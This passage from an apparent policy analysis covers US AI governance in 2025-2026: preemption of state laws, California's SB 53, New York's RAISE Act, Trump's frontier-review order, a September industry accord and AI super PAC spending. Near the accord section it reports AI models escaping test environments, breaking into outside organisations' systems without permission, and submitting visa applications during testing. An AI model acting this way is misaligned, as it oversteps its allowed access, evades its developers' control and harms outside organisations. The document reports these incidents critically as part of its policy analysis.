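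Parents and family groups were mainly concerned about children. Michael Toscano's Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the moratorium, found in a June 2025 poll that voters opposed it by three to one and Trump voters by two to one. In a second poll that September, respondents chose protecting children from chatbots over advancing the AI industry by nine to one. Toscano reported both results in Compact. Questions that make people choose between children and an industry tend to produce such answers. The June result is more useful because it concerns an actual proposal, and it suggests that Republicans who defied the White House on AI took little risk with their voters.

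A third complaint was about jobs and the power of technology companies, and a fourth was religious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, said it was blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than the human one. But a group of Christian ministers who urged the White House to be cautious in May 2025 said they wanted AI to accelerate responsibly, not slow down.

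Religious objectors like Allen share the AI safety movement's fear that machines will displace people altogether. In October 2025 Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Hawley went further than most safety lobbyists in Washington. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to the Energy Department for evaluation before release. Evaluators would look for signs that a system might escape human control, among other dangers.

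The governors' letter could have come from accelerationists apart from its one objection. Blackburn's demands concerned singers and children, and Cruz's compromise nearly satisfied her even though it would have left California's planned law on frontier models exposed to preemption. The safety movement's Republican allies were therefore strong opponents of a broad ban but much less dependable against one that spared the subjects they cared about, as later drafts of preemption did.

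### Trump's order against state AI laws

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He could not displace state laws himself, so he directed officials to make it expensive for states to keep them.

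The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws. It suggested arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or were preempted by existing federal regulations. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to broadband money left over after they had paid for building networks, and other departments were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to explore whether federal rules could override state ones.

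In the order, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a proposal for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but exempt those on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, and a state's own purchases and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, so they did not bind the task force or protect a state's broadband money. After the summer's defeat, however, officials had little political reason to sue over child protection.

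This was legally much weaker than the moratorium. A federal regulation can override state law only if Congress has given the agency the power to write it, and Congress had passed almost nothing on AI. The argument from interstate commerce had also become harder to win after 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. The threat to funding was probably more effective, since a legislature might drop a bill rather than spend years in court over a grant.

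The results by late 2026 were modest. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but the Commerce Department missed the March deadline for its list. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, which Trump had singled out in the order. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May. The lawsuit probably sped this up, but Colorado had already postponed the law, and its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had wanted it changed since he signed it in 2024.

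Private pressure worked better in Republican-led states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah state senators that it opposed a Republican's bill to make frontier developers publish public safety and child protection plans, and the bill died. Democratic states had no partisan reason to comply. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois legislators passed one in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The White House could influence states where few frontier developers are based, but not California, where most of them are.

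### What safety advocates won in California and New York

After Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, Wiener wrote a milder one, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish safety plans that address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers incidents involving weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Companies must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

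A developer has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The safety movement recovered some of the information it had lost when Trump revoked the 2023 order, and the plans are public, unlike the reports under that order. But developers do not have to give California all their red-team test results.

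To get Senate Bill 53 passed, advocates gave up most of what had made the earlier bill controversial. They dropped the requirements that companies take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. Under Senate Bill 53, a company largely sets its own safety standards. If it publishes a weak plan and follows it, the state has few grounds to object, and the law gives officials no power to stop a release.

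New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger measure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to rewrite it, and she signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Advocates kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a new state office to oversee frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

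Both governors who demanded these concessions were Democrats, and Hochul weakened her state's bill while publicly defending New York's right to regulate AI. The White House may have strengthened the companies' bargaining position by threatening to sue, but advocates made most of their 2025 concessions because of the same kind of lobbying that had defeated the 2024 bill. Federal hostility could have helped the advocates slightly, since a Democratic governor could present signing an AI law as standing up to Trump.

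### The rising price of preemption

Outside the budget process, a preemption bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. In March 2026 the White House published the framework Trump had ordered, in which it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but leave their child protection laws in place. The framework proposed few new duties for frontier developers, so Democrats had little reason to support it.

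Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first detailed offer on 4 June, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would impose federal requirements on frontier developers and give CAISI a statutory basis. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft.

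Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies Senate Bill 53, the RAISE Act and the new Illinois law as the targets of the preemption clause. The bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing or reporting incidents. States would keep their powers over child safety, their own purchases and the way people use AI. This is close to the kind of preemption that Blackburn had nearly accepted, except that the federal government would now regulate what the states could not. The Commerce Department would license independent verifiers to check the largest companies continuously. It could also suspend a model, even one still in development or used only inside the company, if the secretary found that the model posed an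 imminent catastrophic risk.

The table compares the bill with the state measures.

| Provision | California bill vetoed in 2024 | Senate Bill 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Way to stop a dangerous model | Developer must be able to shut it down | None | None | Commerce may suspend it for up to 90 days at a time |
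| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum ordinary fine | Share of the cost of training | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

Trahan and Obernolte's bill would restore much of what advocates had given up in California, and in some respects offer more. Safety-minded groups split over whether to accept it. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected to the June draft but supported the new bill once it left other state powers alone, Trahan's office said. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the audits and the enforcement powers, but objected to preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. If a later administration enforced the federal rules weakly, states would have no power to make up for it. Advocates had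 good reason to worry about that, since Trump had quickly cancelled Biden's reporting rules, although a statute is much harder to undo than an order.

In September Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on frontier developers and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides, and noted that no text was public. The duty of care is roughly what Newsom vetoed in 2024. Fifteen months before these negotiations, Cruz had tried to override state laws without replacing them.

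The states and the populists deserve only part of the credit for this change, because AI agents' break-ins at outside companies had also alarmed members of both parties by then. But if the moratorium had passed, its supporters would not have needed to bargain. State laws gave companies a reason to accept a federal law, and the filibuster gave Democrats a say in what it contained.

In *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 essay addressed to accelerationists, Leicht called the result a draw, with neither a moratorium nor substantive regulation. That is a fair description of Congress, but it understates Senate Bill 53, which was already in force. Leicht also thought a draw was a poor result for a party that controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and that accelerationists, by refusing to propose rules, had left other people to write the ones that would eventually pass.

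The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, two House Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety rules and let states adopt stronger ones. The White House had helped to stop Utah from setting its own safeguards nine months earlier. Maloy said the new bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

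## Why the administration turned to frontier-model review in 2026

While Congress was still arguing over state laws, White House officials began planning their own reviews of frontier models. They worried mainly that new models could help people break into the computers that banks, utilities and the government depend on. Few had come to share the AI safety movement's wider fears. Accelerationists wanted companies to release such models quickly, but officials responsible for those computers wanted time to repair them first.

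### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos could also write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic's last public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

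Fixing software flaws takes much longer than finding them. When Anthropic described its tests, over 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Anyone else with a similar model could have found the same flaws and attacked before they were fixed. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected organisations, such as large technology companies and banks, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, which would last only until somebody released a comparable model.

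Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, found that Anthropic's Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025. A newer version later completed all the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests. Both models were well ahead of the trend the institute had estimated in February 2026, when it said models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months.

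The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 should have worried officials more, because if a second company already had a model this capable, Anthropic's restraint would not protect anyone for long.

### From the bank meeting to a draft order

Soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. Bessent and Powell warned the bankers about Mythos's apparent ability to find flaws in the world's software, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The meeting is evidence that the security concern came first, because Bessent acted on it before the White House drafted its order.

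Anthropic was suing the administration over the supply-chain label. Yet by early May, White House staff were writing guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

Officials considered several kinds of review that month. One proposal was an executive order creating a group of executives and officials to design a vetting process for new models, possibly including a formal government review. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House's cyber office was working on a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. White House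 staff briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, though a White House official dismissed talk of an order as speculation.

In early May, without waiting for an order, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their powerful models. CAISI would do the testing, as it already did for OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements from 2024. None of the three new companies, which included Elon Musk's xAI, had signed under Biden. The new agreements were voluntary, and CAISI had few staff for the extra work. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubted that CAISI could review every model companies might submit, noting that developers had released six models in a recent three-month period.

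### The signing that Trump called off

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

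David Sacks spoke to Trump before the signing was cancelled. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Sacks called Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", and "derailed it". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays Politico's report that they spoke on Wednesday night. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign that also involved Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Some reports gave a more mundane reason for the cancellation, that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. The accounts of the lobbying disagree about when it happened and who took part, but all of them include Sacks, who had used up his allotted days as AI czar two months earlier.

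Sacks reportedly argued that an order was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating with the government, that any federal review could slow development and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory.

The third and most serious argument is that once an agency has a process, staff and a list of covered models, a later president or Congress needs to change very little to make review mandatory. Companies that join may also release their models later than rivals that stay out. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded both points but thought the security benefits outweighed them. Frazier had proposed a similar review himself, together with Dean Ball, who drafted much of the AI Action Plan. Frazier and Rozenshtein replied to Sacks that officials would get access to models anyway, through private arrangements with no stable rules, and that if a serious attack came,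 a White House under pressure would improvise something much harsher.

Lennett says Sacks dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", but Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the phrase to an unnamed source who was explaining Trump's decision. The phrase was wrong about the order's supporters, who included the Treasury secretary. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had also written to Trump to ask for a stronger measure, mandatory testing of advanced models.

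### What changed in twelve days

Trump privately signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Most of its text is the same as the leaked May draft.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review. They would build classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether a model it was building would qualify. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". It could then work with officials to choose which partners would get early access to strengthen their defences.

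The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable change. Agencies would consult NIST through the commerce secretary instead of directly through its director.

The draft and the final order include the same disclaimer, word for word, that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The draft Sacks objected to therefore already ruled out the licensing he feared, at least on paper. He was concerned about what might come later, and the final order could not settle that either, because another president could replace it.

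In the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release, as news reports described. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the order does not define these partners, the developer largely controls when the period begins. The paper also argues that officials would not have cut the period by two-thirds if they had thought it did much for safety. That inference is too strong, because the cut reduced the time the government has with a model before other partners see it but did not limit how long those partners could then spend fixing their software. A month might be enough to find out how dangerous a model is, though not to repair everything it can break into.

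The rest of the order mostly concerned the government's own defences. The Treasury would set up the clearinghouse for software flaws, and other agencies would hire more security specialists and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The June order and the 2023 reporting rule

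The June order only partly revived the safety review Trump had abolished, because it did not bring back any duty on companies. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* called the order a "full circle", and Democratic senator Mark Warner complained that Trump had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something".

| | Reporting rule under the 2023 order | June 2026 order |
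|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and owners of very large computing clusters | Federal agencies; developers may choose to take part |
| When | For current and planned training runs; every quarter under the unfinished draft rule | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the government receives | The company's own account of its training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
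| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, among others | Cyberattacks |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Penalty for refusing | Under the Defense Production Act, a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | None |

The June order lets officials test the model itself, but it is narrower in almost every other way. A model that could help someone make a virus, or one that deceived its developers, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

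Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) draws a closer comparison with the promises the Biden White House obtained from leading developers in 2023 to test their systems before release. Those promises were also voluntary. The main difference is that Trump's version focuses on cybersecurity and gives the central decision to an intelligence agency.

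Participation may also be less voluntary than it appears. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not address the consequences for developers that stay out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives, such as expecting government suppliers to take part. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order an imperfect step in the right direction. But he worried that the NSA director, who serves under the defence secretary, had so much discretion that officials could "weaponize" the process against a company they were fighting, such as Anthropic. That worry was reasonable after the Pentagon dispute.

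Little is publicly known about how the review has worked. The commentator Goryachev lists the framework as final by early August, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part, but this is thin evidence. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in June that classified tests would keep at least part of the process out of public view.

### The accord of 29 September

The administration's next shift followed a series of failures at AI companies. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents. With Mythos in April, officials had feared what criminals or foreign governments might do with a capable model. In these later incidents, models broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack, which is much closer to the loss of control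 that the AI safety movement had warned about.

Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology executives signed on 29 September. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, did not sign.

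Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
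3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Banks and other large companies use much the same structure to manage financial risk. It works well when reviewers can report bad news without losing their jobs or contracts, which is harder when the company hires its own auditor. The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including models that act against their developers' intentions. It also adds outside audits, which Biden never required, but it gives the government no access to the models and imposes no legal duties. The signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually want to turn the measures into law.

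Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

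Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax. The accord presented safety as something the companies were already handling, so he could respond to the alarm without retracting that remark.

### A task force and its deadlines

According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. In October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling AI companies to report any such behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

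Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. His vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. Michael took charge of building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would oversee work on the accord. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

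The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after the task force met the six signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

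These dates make the promises easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they are much less useful for judging the quality of the auditor's work. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet both deadlines before anyone outside it had assessed any of its models.

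The same meeting also dealt with AI companies' recent discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". But they gave security officials new reasons to want early warning, eight months after Mythos.

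### Reversal, self-regulation or phone calls?

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and Vance's former counsel, thought the supporters of oversight had won. He wrote that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order" but "lost the war" when Trump signed practically the same document. Arnold & Porter called the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. The strongest evidence for this reading is that Trump kept classified government review of frontier models even after his best-known AI adviser personally appealed to him against it.

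Loring and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, described the order as oversight on the industry's terms. The government can review a model only if its developer agrees, and it cannot block a release. They thought the developers most likely to volunteer were those that already tested their models carefully, so the review would reach the companies that needed it least and miss those that cared mainly about speed. They also noted that Anthropic, whose model had caused the alarm, praised the order within hours. Google and OpenAI welcomed it too. The order drew criticism from opposite ends of politics. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called its voluntary character a fiction that would let officials extend their control over AI.

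If Lennett's account is right, the industry was divided, with Musk and Zuckerberg lobbying against an order that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were prepared to support. Both men then signed the September accord, which let companies supervise themselves and required no government access to their models. This was the easiest form of oversight for the whole industry to accept.

Frazier and Rozenshtein put more weight on how Trump made the decision. They wrote before he signed the June order, when a few calls seemed to have ended months of work. They argued that policy depended on whom the president had talked to last, and that only Congress could make it stable. This explains the cancelled ceremony well, but not why Trump signed almost the same text twelve days later. The threat to banks and government networks remained, and officials who took it seriously could keep raising it after Sacks's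 call.

Bessent was the most important of those officials. The order put his department in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. This was an odd job for the Treasury, and Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this might reflect his influence over the response to Mythos. Susie Wiles also pushed for some oversight, and the order gave her office, through Cairncross, a part in designing the review. Sacks pushed against the review from outside the government. Michael, a government official, shared his suspicion of new rules, but he was also responsible for defence technology, and by October he was building the system for companies to report their models' failures.

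On this evidence, security concerns were probably the reason for the review, while accelerationists and their industry allies had more influence over its terms. They helped to shorten it and keep it voluntary, and they kept a role in what followed. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force commissioned a report on AI risk at its first meeting. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", the last of which is closest to the AI safety movement's concerns. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, will write it.

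## How far the alliance changed the balance between the camps

Whether accelerationists gained ground under Trump depends on the measure. Five indicators cover most of what the two camps compete for: binding federal duties on developers, access to officials, money for politics and advocacy, public opinion, and the strength of each side's organisations. The table compares them shortly before Trump took office, a year later and in early December 2026.

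| Indicator | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal duties on frontier developers | Report large training runs and safety tests | None | None |
| Access to officials | A safety institute inside the Commerce Department | Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios in the White House | Sacks advises from outside; security officials run a voluntary review; Amodei has dined with Trump |
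| Money for federal elections | No large AI committee on either side | Accelerationist network claims $125 million; safety network is weeks old | Accelerationist network has spent $37.3 million, safety network $26.4 million |
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Organisations | Safety groups can pass a California bill but not prevent a veto | Both camps have national campaign networks | Both networks are still active; the safety one says it raised $80 million by June |

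### Rules and access

Accelerationists won all they could on federal duties, but there was little to win because Biden had imposed only a light reporting duty. Nothing binding has replaced it. The June 2026 review and the September accord are voluntary, and the White House task force backed its October demand for incident reports with warnings rather than a regulation.

When state law is included, the largest AI developers probably had more legal duties in late 2026 than on the day Biden left office, even though the federal government had removed its own requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied to them since January 2026.

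Access is the hardest of the five to quantify, because reporters cover meetings between famous people but a researcher's call with a junior official usually leaves no public record. The appointments clearly favoured accelerationists in 2025. Access was more mixed by late 2026, but the safety camp's came mainly through Anthropic. The government wanted to use Anthropic's models and feared what others might do with them. A non-profit without a model has much less to offer officials, even if its arguments are good.

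### The money behind each camp

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described a $100 million network that would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding back the industry. Its positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, then the White House AI czar. The network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, complained of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and called their own side "the counterforce", which is close to the textbook definition of a countermovement.

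They copied the method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto also works. According to Leicht, Fairshake spent heavily against a few candidates so that their visible defeats would frighten the rest of Congress.

Estimates of how much Leading the Future raised vary widely. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office gives the network's own figure as $125 million by the end of 2025. By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million with its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile by a project that tracks technology companies' election spending, counts $80.8 million for the super PACs. Part of the gap may be money for Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Greg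 and Anna Brockman jointly gave another $25 million. These gifts make up about 93 per cent of the disclosed total.

The safety camp responded within months with a network called Public First. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads its committee for Democrats, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads its committee for Republicans. According to Citation Needed, the Republican committee was registered on 25 November 2025. The committees' parent non-profit, Public First Action, said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million.

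Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on condition that the group did not use it to influence federal elections. Anthropic is the group's only publicly disclosed donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. By 30 September, the non-profit had passed about $24 million to the three super PACs, according to donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. If the group kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from undisclosed donors. This is awkward for a movement that asks AI companies to disclose more, and it leaves a gap in the data on who funds its politics.

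Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on federal candidates and Public First about $26.4 million, a much narrower gap than anyone comparing an industry's revenue with a few foundations' grants would have expected at the end of 2024. But these totals leave out Meta, which ran its own committees. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Meta had put $45 million into fighting state AI bills and was putting another $65 million into two committees, one for each party. With that money included, the companies that wanted fewer rules had a clear advantage.

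### What the 2026 elections showed

The largest contest between the two networks was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

The result was a defeat for Public First, which had put more than half of its spending into one losing candidate. Leading the Future did not gain much either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Leicht had pointed out before the vote that the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought him donations, and that a defeat frightens other politicians only if everyone agrees on what caused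 it.

After the primaries the networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had $31.5 million on hand at mid-year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how far the public had turned against AI.

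The table shows seven of the closer races in which the two networks spent money. The sums come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of the money went to primaries earlier in the year.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Annie Andrews (D) |
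| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado, 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
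| Alabama, 2nd District | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |

Leading the Future backed one winner out of four and Public First two out of four, but party explains these results better than AI does. Democrats won six of the seven races, whichever network had opposed them, in an election that gave their party control of Congress. There is a clear sign that AI money hurt the candidate who received it in only one of the seven races, in South Carolina, where Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

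Overall win rates are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) mainly criticises these committees for giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win and then counting the victories. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent, but it won only 10 of 18 competitive races.

The totals by party can also mislead. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI committees of all kinds spent $79 million, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Nearly half the Democratic figure came from the fight over Bores, because money spent against one Democrat in a primary counts as help for another. Leading the Future spent slightly more on supporting Republicans than on everything else combined.

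Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. This anger hurts accelerationists, who need data centres, and helps the safety movement, which does not control it. Someone who votes against a data centre next door may not have a view on testing frontier models.

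### Public opinion barely moved

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The results are in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
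| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
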